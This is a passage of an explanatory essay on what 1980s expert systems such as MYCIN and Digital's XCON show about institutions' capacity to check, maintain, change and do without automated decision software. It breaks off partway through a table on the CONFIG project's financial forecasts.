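# What the expert systems era shows about institutions overseeing automated judgment

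## Expert systems and what it takes to oversee them

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules that come from human specialists. Companies, hospitals and governments began using them around 1980 for jobs like diagnosing infections, configuring computers and assessing welfare claims. Expert systems were fashionable for about a decade, but many of their rules still run inside ordinary software, so institutions have had more than forty years of practice at handing part of their judgment to machines and then trying to oversee them.

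Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, defined them as programs that solve problems demanding significant human expertise. He described their knowledge as a combination of facts that everyone in a field accepts and heuristics, the mostly private rules of good guessing that experts seldom discuss. *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a US government survey, quotes this definition.

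The full set of if-then rules is the rule base. A separate part, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to a case and applies them. A working memory holds the facts of the case and the engine's conclusions so far. Conventional programs mixed knowledge with the methods for using it, which, as Gevarter explains, made them difficult to change. With an expert system, at least ideally, a person could add or remove rules without changing the engine.

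Getting the rules was the slow part. A knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, usually for weeks or months, and wrote the expert's knowledge as rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the engineer then ran the rules on test cases, traced any mistake back through the chain of rules that had led to it, and asked the expert what needed changing.

### Four rules and one claimant

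Suppose a country pays a weekly allowance to people on low incomes. A knowledge engineer has sat down with a senior benefits officer and written four rules:

1. If the claimant is 16 or over, and lives in the country, and meets the work test, and is in need, then the claimant is entitled to the allowance.
2. If the claimant works under 35 hours a week and is looking for more work, then the claimant meets the work test.
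3. If the claimant works under 35 hours a week and regularly cares for a severely disabled person, then the claimant meets the work test.
4. If the household's income is below $250 a week, then the claimant is in need.

The rules are invented, but the age limit, the 35 hours and the concession for carers have counterparts in 1980s British law. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues describe in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* how two people with no previous experience turned most of the entitlement rules for Supplementary Benefit, about 120 pages of legislation, into some 450 clauses in around two months.

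For example, a claimant named Ana is 34, works 20 hours a week and earns $190. She is not looking for more hours because she looks after her severely disabled mother, who lives with her and has a pension of $160 a week. A clerk starts the program with Ana's form on the desk.

The engine uses backward chaining, working from the conclusion it has to establish to the facts that would establish it. Only Rule 1 leads to entitlement, so the engine takes that rule's conditions in order. No rule yields a person's age, so a question appears on the screen and the clerk types 34. The engine gets residence the same way. Rules 2 and 3 both lead to the work test, so the engine treats it as a subgoal and tries Rule 2 first. The clerk enters 20 hours, then "no" for looking for more work, and Rule 2 fails. Rule 3 also needs the hours, but working memory already holds them, so the only new question is whether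 Ana regularly cares for a severely disabled person. The clerk types "yes", Rule 3 succeeds, and the work test is met.

The remaining condition is need, which only Rule 4 can establish. The household's income is $190 plus $160, or $350, so Rule 4 fails. Rule 1 therefore fails too, and with no other rule to try, the program displays a refusal.

The program is designed to refuse a claim it cannot prove, so it refused Ana the allowance without ever proving that she has no right to it. If the engineer forgets to write a rule, the result is a run of refusals with no error message. The clerk also had to judge whether "regularly" in Rule 3 applied. Bench-Capon and colleagues likewise left terms that the law does not define, such as "hard to heat", largely to the user. Users therefore supply a fair amount of the judgment, and nothing in the logic checks it.

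(An engine can also run forwards, from the facts to whatever follows from them. Without some guidance, this derives everything derivable, useful or not.)

Many systems also had a part that explained their answers. The model for it was MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections such as meningitis. When MYCIN displayed a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule being applied, with the conditions already met listed separately from those still open. Typing HOW brought up the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or the reply "You said so" if the doctor had supplied the fact. These explanations drew on a record of the whole consultation. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record as a tree of goals that stored whether each rule had succeeded and, if it had failed, why. In Ana's case, the record would show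 that Rule 4 failed because her income was $350.

MYCIN could show which rule it had used, which is much more than most software offers, but it could not explain why the rule was right. Clancey, one of MYCIN's own researchers, ran into this limit when he tried to teach medical students from its rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and discolours permanent teeth, but the rule base did not contain that reason. Physicians often did no better when Clancey asked them to justify rules they followed every day.

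### Boom and decline

Shadbolt (1989) reports in *Expert systems* that people were still arguing about which program counted as the first expert system. One candidate is DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the late 1960s that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. The other usual candidate is MYCIN, begun in 1972. Its builders later removed the medical rules and kept the rest as EMYCIN, which became the template for the "shell", an empty expert system that a customer could fill with rules on another subject.

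Shells gave start-ups a product to sell, and from 1980 they could point to XCON as a showpiece. It configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Japan's Fifth Generation computing project alarmed the American and British governments into starting large programmes of their own, and Britain's was worth £350 million. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion a year in 1985. In *AI* (2018), the Computer History Museum's transcript of a meeting of the industry's pioneers, Brad Allen of the company Inference recalls taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as its product shipped, but he calls this "an illusion because it was all early adopters."

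The market for expert systems began to collapse in the late 1980s. Senator describes the systems as brittle, with answers that became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They also could not learn, and they were expensive to build and maintain. Communications of the ACM instead emphasizes customers' difficulties. Most companies struggled to build the skills to use the software, and found that they had to hire new experts to look after a system meant to automate expertise.

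The pioneers disagree about whether there was ever real demand for expert systems. Paul Harmon, who covered the industry as a newsletter writer, told the Computer History Museum meeting that there never was, and several others there flatly rejected this. If buyers never needed the programs, the collapse was about salesmanship and had little to do with oversight. But there is decent evidence that a lack of skills was at least part of the cause. Shadbolt, writing while the British market was still active, complained of a shortage of trained knowledge engineers, courses with no agreed syllabus, and employers who expected staff to retrain without time or help. Consistent with this, Harmon also said that a rule base that changed hands would be out of date within a year or two unless somebody maintained it.

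Rule-based software remained in use. Database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their own products. Several of the old vendors began calling their products "business rules" and sold them to banks and government agencies, which mostly wanted to encode procedures they already had in a rulebook. Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had 300 people working on rules. According to the Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025), most modernized state benefit systems in the United States depend on a "rules engine", which is similar to Ana's program. It applies coded policy to a claimant's data and produces a first decision for a caseworker to review.

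### The five abilities

Oversight capacity is an institution's ability to know where a system is used, check its answers independently, trace a wrong answer to its cause, change or stop the system, and do the work without it.

Adding a mistake to Ana's case shows what each one involves. Suppose the law bases need on the claimant's own income, but the engineer misheard and wrote "household". Ana earns $190, which is below $250, so she should have received the money. The Digital Government Hub reports that in 2023 officials discovered a similar mistake in 29 US states, where systems were checking renewals of public health insurance by household instead of by person. Hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost their cover.

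To oversee the system, head office needs a list of the branches that run the program, the claims it handles and the version of the rules each branch has. That list can be incomplete, because somebody may have copied Rule 4 into a spreadsheet for renewals, or into a web page that tells people whether it is worth applying. If nobody remembers a copy, that copy will still have the old rule after the others are corrected. State agencies today keep eligibility rules in decades-old mainframe code, in spreadsheets and in the products of outside firms, sometimes in all three.

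To check an answer independently, a person has to work the claim out from Ana's papers and the law, without relying on the program's result. Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system was built as specified (that its rules do not contradict each other, for example), from validation, checking that its answers are right for the cases it will meet. If the specification itself contains the word "household", the four rules pass verification. Only validation would catch the error, and only if the checker goes back to the law. The British clerks who assessed Supplementary Benefit had no formal legal training and worked from an official handbook about as long as the legislation. The government amended the two separately, and Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed they agreed. A checker who has only the handbook may repeat the program's mistake.

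Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. A caseworker who reviews forty decisions a day, nearly all of them right, tends to stop checking them carefully. One design in the same paper by Bench-Capon and colleagues looks promising as a remedy. The clerk assesses the claim first, the program flags any disagreement, and the clerk settles it, so there is always a human answer to compare with the machine's.

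An explanation facility can trace the refusal to Rule 4 in a minute. Finding out why Rule 4 contains the word "household" could take weeks, because the answer is in the engineer's interview notes or in the memory of an engineer who has left. Citing the relevant section of the law in each rule would help a good deal. Outside suppliers make the job harder. The Digital Government Hub notes that agencies often have trouble finding the source of an error in today's benefit systems, because they may have limited access to the software and its rules.

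In this case, changing the system means changing one word, but it is hard to know whether that change is safe. Clancey reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them hard to modify, partly because the order of the conditions inside a rule could carry a meaning that nobody had recorded. Stopping the system requires a manager with the authority to switch it off during working hours and a plan for the queue at the counter.

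The fifth ability is having a plan for the queue. If the office discovers the mistake after two years, someone has to reassess every refusal under Rule 4 by hand. Only clerks who still know how to get from a form and a statute to a decision can do that. If the office's experienced clerks have retired, or have spent the two years typing replies to prompts, it has no one who can do the work. This is skill erosion, the loss of people's ability to do or judge a task because a system does it for them. It also weakens independent checking, which depends on the same people.

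Many organizations bought expert systems because they had too few people with the relevant skill. Denny Brown of the company Teknowledge told the Computer History Museum meeting about a fraud-detection program for GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors. GMAC had two people who knew how to spot trouble in a car dealer's books, and they could not keep up.

### Learning or dependence

Institutions now use many narrow AI systems, each built for one kind of task, such as reading scans or scoring loan applications. General systems, able to do most kinds of intellectual work, may come next. By then, the institutions in charge of the narrow systems may have built up their capacity for oversight or lost it.

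Institutions may learn from overseeing an expert system. An office that caught the mistake in Rule 4 would have a file of test cases, a routine for blind rechecks, a person whose job is the rules, and a manager who has once switched a program off. Most of that would carry over to a harder system. But institutions may also come to depend on the program. Each year that it is mostly right, the office has less reason to pay people who can tell when it is wrong, and the checking budget looks more like waste. By the time the office adopts a far more capable system, it is worse at judging than it was before it automated anything.

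Both could be true of different institutions, or of the same one ten years apart. The telling evidence is what an institution kept paying for after the novelty wore off, and whether anyone there could still do the job. Expert systems are also an easier test of oversight than large language models, because a person can read a rule. A large language model's knowledge lies in an enormous number of numerical weights, which Senator describes as difficult if not impossible for humans to examine. An institution that managed its expert systems well may have succeeded partly because the rules were readable, so a failure to keep track of those rules is stronger evidence about overseeing later systems than a success is.

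## XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation: checking and maintaining a system in daily use

Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, its program for configuring computer orders, in one of its factories in January 1980. By the end of that year it had people checking the program's output, a form for reporting mistakes, and a group of 12 to deal with them. Much of the early evidence comes from the program's author, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist John McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), who was frank about what went wrong. (McDermott called the program R1. XCON was Digital's name for it.)

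Digital let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780, the model XCON started with, had about 90 of the roughly 420 components Digital supported, including cabinets, disk drives, controllers and cables. Before assembly, people called technical editors checked each order for missing parts and parts that would not work together, and wrote instructions for the technicians. Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, describes this step in *R1 And Beyond* as a bottleneck the company had tried many times to automate.

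XCON did the technical editors' job. It took a customer's order, added any missing parts, and produced diagrams showing where everything went. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives two of its rules in English. One of them, in plainer words, is:

- If the program is currently assigning devices to controllers,
- and there is a disk drive with two ports that has no controller yet,
- and the program has already established which type of controller the drive needs and how many devices that type can support,
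- and two controllers of that type have nothing attached to them,
- then connect the drive to both controllers, and record that the two now belong together and have one device each.

The engine ran forwards. It repeatedly found the rules that matched the half-finished configuration and applied one, about a thousand times per order. The first condition of the rule above names a subtask, and conditions like it kept the rules in a sensible sequence. If two rules matched and one was a more specific version of the other, the engine applied the specific one, so an engineer could add an exception without changing the general rule.

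McDermott's first version of XCON had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that it held about half the knowledge it needed, and this guess turned into a promise to Digital that by the end of September 1979, XCON would configure at least 75% of orders correctly and the rest would be easy to fix. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then the program had about 750 rules, because special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could not list these situations in advance but recognized them when they saw a wrong diagram, so the rule base improved only where somebody had noticed a mistake.

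### The 1979 test

In October and November 1979, Digital tested whether XCON was good enough to replace human configurers. It ran the 50 most recent orders through the program, and six experts checked the diagrams in batches of ten. The first order took them eight hours, the second took two, and the others took about an hour each, for a total of about 58 hours. After each batch they sent faulty rules to McDermott and faulty component descriptions to Vaidis Mongirdas, a Digital engineer. The failed orders went through again with the next batch.

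The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and were extremely impressed. Ten of the 12 concerned details that human configurers never worked out. The experts also thought XCON would probably do a better job than people, because people's attention lapses. Digital decided to start using XCON in at least one plant and extend it to the others as soon as possible.

If each of the 12 mistakes fell in a different order, 24% of the 50 orders were wrong. The true share could have been lower, because some orders may have had two mistakes, or a little higher, because McDermott's 1980 paper counts pieces of faulty knowledge, and one bad rule can cause errors in several orders. If only the two mistakes at the human level of detail count, the figure falls to about 4%.

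Fifty orders is a small sample for either figure. At 95% confidence, 12 bad orders in 50 are consistent with a true error rate of about 14% to 37%, and 2 in 50 with a rate of about 1% to 14%. So even on the lenient count, the test could not show that XCON would get 90% of orders right.

The sample was even less informative about rare faults. A fault that affects one order in a hundred has a 60% chance of never turning up in 50 orders. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next case brings something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If each of the 12 faults turned up once, the fifty-first order had about a 24% chance of exposing a thirteenth, even though McDermott and Mongirdas had already fixed the first 12. The real chance may have been lower, because they made corrections after every ten orders and some of the corrected faults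 might otherwise have come up again. If most faults are rare, fixing the ones found in a test sample barely changes the error rate.

The test on 50 orders gave Digital a decent reason to start a supervised trial of XCON. Six people who knew the job had looked closely at real orders and found nothing that alarmed them. Digital did keep a person between the program and the factory floor.

### The supervisor and the forms

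The technical editor for VAX-11/780 systems became what McDermott called XCON's "supervisor". The supervisor examined each set of diagrams and gave the correct ones to the technicians. Faulty component descriptions went to Mongirdas, and faulty rules were left until McDermott's monthly visit from Carnegie Mellon.

The supervisor was a sensible choice, having done the job by hand and being able to recognize a good configuration without the program. But approving a finished diagram is easier than drawing one, and automation bias tends to set in under these conditions. Digital also had a second check, because XCON's output went to plants that did final assembly and testing, where a cable that was too short would be obvious. The benefits office in Ana's case has no such check, since a refused claimant looks the same whether the refusal was right or wrong.

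Digital spent several months deciding who should own the program. It settled on a group of 12 under a manager named Arnold Kraft. Three people collected component data, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on what Digital called process development, which meant getting information to and from XCON's users. Seven had started by August 1980 and the rest by December.

One of the group's first steps was a problem report form. Supervisors filled one in whenever they thought XCON had configured a system wrongly. Mongirdas then decided whether it really had and, if so, why. Between May and the end of December, forms came in for about 40% of orders, and the problems fell fairly evenly into five classes. Each class therefore accounts for about 8% of orders:

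| What Mongirdas found | Share of all orders | Who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong component description | about 8% | Data collection |
| Wrong rule | about 8% | Program maintenance |
| Missing rule | about 8% | Program maintenance |
| Mistake in entering the order | about 8% | Process development |
| No problem: the person reporting it was confused | about 8% | Process development |

XCON was at fault in three of the five classes, which together covered about 24% of orders, assuming one form per order and one cause per form. In another 8% of orders, the configuration was wrong because the input was wrong.

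Digital's managers had expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the test. It configured only about 76% correctly, and McDermott reports that this disturbed many people. He explains that the program had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

That seems right, but the figure should not have surprised anyone who had read the test results strictly. The upper estimate from the test was also 24%, and McDermott had promised almost exactly that in 1979, when he committed to 75%. He does not explain where the 90% came from. It may have come from the lenient count of two mistakes in 50, which gives 96%. Anyone who also assumed that the corrections had removed most of the remaining faults would have thought 90% cautious.

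The two figures of 24% agree partly by luck. By June 1980 the average order had grown noticeably more complex, the forms could count only what supervisors noticed, and the program was no longer the one the experts had tested. In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in a newer version of its rule language, which cut it from about 750 rules to about 500. McDermott describes no second formal test after the rewrite. In effect, the supervisors' forms served as the test of the new version, on live orders.

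McDermott came to value the forms for this reason. They amounted to continuous testing, which he thought particularly important while a rule base was young and its task kept changing. If a fifth of the forms reported problems that did not exist, that is also good evidence that supervisors were willing to doubt the program and were not rubber-stamping it at this stage. But the forms counted only false alarms, not the errors that supervisors missed. To measure those, Digital would have needed a second editor to configure a sample of orders without seeing XCON's answer.

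### A correct answer to the wrong question

Daily use also exposed a problem that the experts' test could hardly have found. In July 1980, half a year after regular use began, a manager at the plant mentioned that XCON would be more helpful if it didn't complete incomplete orders. This surprised McDermott, because completing them was one of the main reasons for building XCON.

About 20% of orders arrived incomplete. The plant assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover components as spares. XCON's diagrams showed the complete machine instead of the partial one the technicians had to build, so the technicians could not use them for these orders. The experts in 1979 had checked the diagrams for correctness, and a diagram can be correct even when it includes parts missing from the order.

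The repair took less than a month of one person's work. For an incomplete order, XCON now produced a second configuration that left out the components whose prerequisites were missing. The plant then asked for separate layout rules for large customers buying many similar machines. McDermott added both features with almost no change to the existing rules, as the promoters of rule-based programs had always predicted.

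Validating a system requires knowing how people will use its answers. Digital learned this because the supervisors were inside the plant and could complain to someone.

### Who could change the rules

For most of 1980, Digital could not have maintained XCON alone. Nobody in the new group knew the rule language, and most of them were engineers with no background in AI. Polit writes that they were at a severe disadvantage and needed about a year, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over. McDermott is more optimistic, writing that it took about three months to become proficient in the language, after which the new maintainers could make suitable changes whenever a gap in the rules came to light. The accounts are compatible if learning to correct a rule is much quicker than learning to run the whole system. By January 1981, Digital planned to do all further work itself.

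This was a deliberate transfer of skill from a supplier to a user, and it cost at most a year's salary for a dozen people. But when Digital built XSEL, a related program that helped salespeople put together orders, the people who maintained XCON had no time to maintain XSEL as well. So the company set up a training programme in which students took a 14-week course in AI and then spent nine months as apprentices building expert systems. Several groups inside Digital were also competing for the few experienced AI people, and no central authority decided which projects to fund. Digital eventually set up an AI Technology Center to coordinate the groups.

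### Half the rules every year

XCON grew from about 500 rules in June 1980 to about 850 in December, mainly because it was useful enough to extend. About 100 of the new rules filled gaps that the problem forms had revealed. The other 250 added features, such as the second pass for incomplete orders and planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room.

Polit's article, from a talk given in 1983, gives the number of rules as 2,500. By that November there were 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history that relies on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and his Digital colleague Judith Bachant. By 1987 there were 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

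XCON had to change as Digital's catalogue changed. Each new disk drive or cabinet needed a description, and often new rules about which parts it could be combined with. In their 1993 paper *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who were building a similar program for AT&T, cite Digital's own estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. They also point out that the people who maintain such a program do not control the schedule. If it cannot handle a new product on the day the product goes on sale, it is not much use to the sales force.

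Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. Work done in 1980 gives a rough idea of the staff this would take. The second pass for incomplete orders required about 50 rules and less than one month of one person's time. The room-planning feature required about 100 rules and, on one reading of McDermott, three months from each of two people. Those rates are roughly 17 to 50 rules per person per month. If changing a rule takes as long as writing one, 3,100 changes would occupy between 5 and 15 people full time. This estimate is probably too low, because the 1980 rule base was about a seventh of the size. Keeping the 1980 ratio of five maintainers to 850 rules gives about 36 maintainers for 6,200 rules, not counting anyone who kept the component descriptions current.

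These are rough estimates, and Digital's real headcount could have been quite different, but the order of magnitude seems right. XCON relieved a bottleneck of technical editors, but it needed a permanent staff of its own, with a scarcer skill. Polit had already said that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

The length of the training made it harder to keep up with XCON's changing rules. The course and apprenticeship together took about a year, and half of the rules in force when a new maintainer started would have changed by the end. Testing had the same problem, because half of the program covered by any full check, however careful, would be replaced within a year.

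Size also made each change harder. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, drawing on a 1988 case study by Bernd Neumann, reports that developers struggled more and more to make the rules fire in the proper order. Some rules served several situations, and changing a rule to suit one of them could obscure its original purpose. Clancey found the same problem in MYCIN, whose rules hid meaning in the order of their conditions, but XCON's rule base was many times larger and a factory relied on it every day. Each XCON rule was readable on its own, but nobody could read 6,200 of them and predict what they would do together.

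In response, Digital developed a new rule-based language, RIME, and by 1987 was writing XCON's successor in it. After the 1980 rewrite, McDermott had observed that knowledge could only be acquired piece by piece, and that adding it this way leaves a rule base convoluted and hard for a maintainer to follow. He thought that one rewrite would probably not be enough. Digital also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize, because, according to Wright and colleagues, the product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain.

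It is less clear whether RIME solved the problem, because Soloway and colleagues were assessing the potential of a program still under construction, and Bachant worked at Digital. AT&T's engineers instead kept the facts about each product in a single place, written in a language whose built-in checks caught many contradictions. They found this much easier to keep up to date. Their program could also check a configuration that a customer had drawn up by hand, so people and the program could each produce an answer.

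Soloway and colleagues also describe XCON's performance in 1987 as satisfactory, so a manager who looked only at the quality of that year's orders would have had little reason to worry. But Digital's ability to change the program was declining, and only the maintainers could see it. I think this is the most useful finding in the XCON record, because the usual measures of a system, accuracy and savings, would not have shown the decline.

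### Accuracy, savings and the people who used to do it

Later reports of XCON's accuracy are much better than the figures for 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a teaching page from Middlesex University, says it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. The page does not say who measured this or what counted as a mistake, and both matter, since accuracy in the 1979 test was either 76% or 96% depending on the level of detail. Still, such an improvement is plausible after six years of problem reports.

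XCON processed 80,000 orders in six or seven years, or about 12,000 a year, so an accuracy of 95–98% would mean between 240 and 600 wrong orders annually. McDermott worried in 1981 that XCON's supporters had not accepted that it would keep making mistakes. He thought they saw it as a program that could be finished, when it was closer to an expert. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead," he wrote. He doubted whether Digital, or any large corporation, would be emotionally prepared to give real responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

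The same page puts the savings at $25 million a year. Teaching notes from the University of Auckland give about $40 million, which they attribute to Digital itself, and add that XCON cost many millions to develop. Spread over 12,000 orders, the two figures come to roughly $2,000 and $3,300 an order. Those amounts are plausible for machines that sold for six-figure sums, but neither source shows how the total was calculated or whether it allows for the cost of the maintenance staff. Independent evidence was scarce at the time. Sviokla (1989), in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, complained that little of the research on such systems evaluated their effect on the performance of the firms using them. XCON was probably worth having, but the exact savings are less certain.

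XCON still depended on the skill of the technical editors. The VAX-11/780 editor became the supervisor, and according to KubeDojo, other former editors became reviewers and mentors who watched the output and reported gaps in the rules to the developers.

The first supervisors could judge a diagram because they had spent years drawing them, but somebody who took the job in 1986 would have learned it by looking at XCON's diagrams. The training programme at Digital that Polit describes taught people to build and maintain expert systems, with no mention of configuring a computer by hand. Reviewing had also become duller. In 1980 about one order in three came out wrong, often enough to keep a reviewer alert. At the accuracy reported for 1986, a reviewer would find an error in one order out of every 20 to 50. The evidence doesn't settle whether reviewers' skills eroded at Digital, but the conditions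 for it were there.

Doing without XCON would have been even harder. By the time of Polit's talk, it was configuring every VAX-11 made in the United States. A few reviewers and mentors could have checked a sample of those orders but could not have configured them all. XCON also worked out details that the human configurers had never attempted.

Digital was still investing in its configuration systems at the end of the 1980s. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, Barker and O'Connor (1989) reviewed ten years of lessons from building them. When and why XCON stopped running is poorly documented. Digital declined during the 1990s, and its competitor Compaq eventually bought it, as Rufus Pollock recounts in notes on Edgar Schein's history of the company. XCON's rules described how Digital's parts fitted together, so they could not have been much use for long after that.

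## What became of the commercial expert systems of the 1980s

Most companies did not keep their expert systems for as long as Digital kept XCON. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) conducted a telephone survey of an important group of systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, covering how long each had stayed in use, whether it had met its technical and economic goals, and how the company had managed it. By 1992, most of the systems had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, but about a third were still thriving.

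Losing two-thirds of the systems in five years is equivalent to losing about 20% of those remaining each year, which halves the number in a little over three years. The builders had expected them to last longer. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* opens with a passage from the boom that described expertise, once inside a program, as "essentially immortal."

It's hard to say how bad this is without a figure for ordinary business software of the same age. Companies were replacing a lot of software then because the machines it ran on were changing. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight long-lived programs they had helped build at Nokia. Five were still in use, or possibly still in use, and four of those five had moved from Lisp, the AI researchers' programming language, to ordinary languages and personal computers.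 A company that could not pay for that move would have lost its system even if its rules were good.

Gill found that the systems fell out of use mainly for managerial reasons, not because they performed badly or failed to pay for themselves. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from building to maintenance went wrong, or the organization's priorities shifted. Nokia's DXCON, for example, configured telephone exchanges, as XCON configured computers, and was used for several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it around 1997 because the fixed-line exchange business had become less important.

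Whether users accepted an expert system seems to have depended on how it changed their jobs. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, tested this on systems from the same period, using the prediction from job design research that people will keep using a tool that gives them more control over a task or makes it less routine, regardless of any gain in speed or accuracy. The records of long-term use fitted this prediction.

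The figure of one-third is probably the most reliable part of the 1995 study, since people can usually say over the telephone whether a program is still running. If anything, it is too high for expert systems in general. The catalogue listed programs that somebody had already reported as successes, and a thriving system is easier to trace than one whose developers have scattered. (One thing pulls the other way: a company may have dropped the program and kept its rules inside other software.)

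The causes are less certain, because the evidence for them comes from managers' recollections. A manager explaining in 1992 why a project ended in 1989 has had time to settle on an account, and it is more comfortable to say that priorities changed than that the system was no good. Managerial and technical failures are also hard to separate. If salespeople refuse to use a program because it is slow, the failure could be classed as either.

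### Counting the systems in use

Published reports gave a much rosier picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use and concluded that they had become indispensable to effective management. Of the papers, 97% dated from 1986 or later.

The people who built an expert system usually wrote about it soon after launch, and few reported later that the company had switched it off. Nurminen and colleagues complain that published descriptions commonly cover prototypes or programs in use for only a short time. Candid accounts of failure, such as Sloane's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by the United States Navy* (1991), were scarce.

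If the 440 systems entered service evenly from 1986 to 1993 and companies lost them at Gill's rate of 20% a year, roughly 200 would still have been running at the end of 1993. The true number could be quite different because Gill's systems were mostly older, but a list that adds systems and never removes them will overstate how many are in use.

Other counts relied on people with a stake in the answer. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* reports what 74 knowledge engineers thought of their systems' benefits and their dealings with users. Paul Harmon's newsletter based its annual market review largely on what vendors said about their sales and about what customers did with the products. The issue from about January 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, calls this method "less than scientific".

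The literature probably missed some of the best systems as well as most of the failures. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, visited companies likely to have interesting applications and found that the closer a project came to giving a real advantage, the less its owners would disclose. Even the most experienced companies they found had only 8 to 12 working applications each. A slightly larger group had 2 to 5, and some famous names in the field had yet to put one into business use. A later survey of British organizations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found very little use, often in routine roles.

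However, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, analysts at the consultancy Ovum, thought there were already far too many individual applications for anyone to track. Both could be right if most of the systems were tiny. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemicals company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. A program like that is cheap, and head office may not know it exists. The first of the five abilities, knowing where a system is used, was therefore already in doubt for a large part of the market.

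### When the developers left

The developers of expert systems were often the only people who could say whether an answer was right for the right reason. Losing them was therefore worse for oversight than the staffing problem that most discussions of the market describe.

What became of a system depended largely on how the company had gathered the expertise. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins describe companies in which the experts wrote the rules themselves. More commonly, a knowledge engineer worked with an expert who could follow the program's reasoning. In both cases somebody in the business could still read the rules after the engineer had gone. But some engineers interviewed the experts separately and wrote rules that the experts could not fully follow. When such an engineer left, the expert could still notice an odd answer but needed a programmer to find the rule behind it, and the programmer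 could not judge whether the rule was right.

The content of the rules made this harder. Ana's benefits office could at least check Rule 4 against a statute. In business, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins wrote, part of a program might reflect "solely what Fred says he does". If Fred has retired and the engineer has moved to another company, nobody left can tell whether a strange rule is a typing mistake or the most valuable thing Fred knew. Their survey also found projects that depended too heavily on a single departmental manager and had never had a critical review of their knowledge engineering.

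A company in that position could retrain somebody, leave the rules as they were, or stop using the program. Retraining was expensive. Communications of the ACM reports that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and that few other companies could sustain a similar effort, partly because a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Companies whose systems survived tended to pay for retraining. *Evolutionary Steps in Expert Systems Projects* follows two successful systems, one at General Electric Motors and one at IBM, and lists developing new expertise inside the company among the steps both went through.

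d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins were more relaxed about upkeep, which they thought far less onerous than for large conventional programs. That may be fair for the systems they saw, which typically took between three months and two years of one person's effort to build. But most were also too young for anybody to know what maintaining them for ten years would be like.

Leaving the rules alone was the riskiest choice, because the program kept giving answers. The Finnish bank OKO used a program called MATIAS to analyse applications for farming loans. It had a few thousand if-then rules, and Nurminen and colleagues, who had been involved in building the Nokia group's programs, report the usual difficulties in checking and maintaining them. Its users were customer agents in bank branches, not loan specialists. The researchers describe ordinary users of this kind as relying "more or less blindly" on the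 results, with neither the interest nor the competence to analyse the reasoning. More than fifteen years after work on MATIAS began, the researchers gave its lifetime as "1986–today(?)".

There is no evidence that MATIAS made bad loans. Gill's data cannot show how often developers left before a project began to fail, and in some companies they may have left because it was already failing. Either way, the company ended up with a rule base it could not safely change.

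### CONFIG, a program that nobody could stop

In one of the best-documented failures, the project's leaders stayed for a decade, and that caused a different problem. Keil (1995), in *Pulling the plug*, studied computing projects that keep absorbing money without reaching their objective. His example from AI was CONFIG, at a large computer maker that the accounts call CompuSys. The manufacturing division already had a successful program named Verifier. In the early 1980s it set out to build a second one, which would help sales representatives put together error-free configurations before quoting a price. (This closely resembles Digital's XCON and XSEL, but the accounts do not identify the company.)

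McGraw Hill's teaching case *CompuSys* describes the history of CONFIG. Between November 1981 and January 1982, a small group of sales representatives tried a prototype and complained that it was slow, hard to use and unconnected to their price quotation system. The two project leaders promised to fix these problems and have CONFIG in sales offices during 1983, but they missed that date. In 1985 the engineers linked CONFIG to the quotation system, but the representatives who used it took longer to produce a quote than those who didn't.

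Meanwhile, the financial case stayed excellent. Three times, analysts worked out the project's net present value, meaning its expected gains minus its costs, with later years counting for less:

| Year of forecast | Years covered | Net present value | State of CONFIG |
|---|---|---|---|
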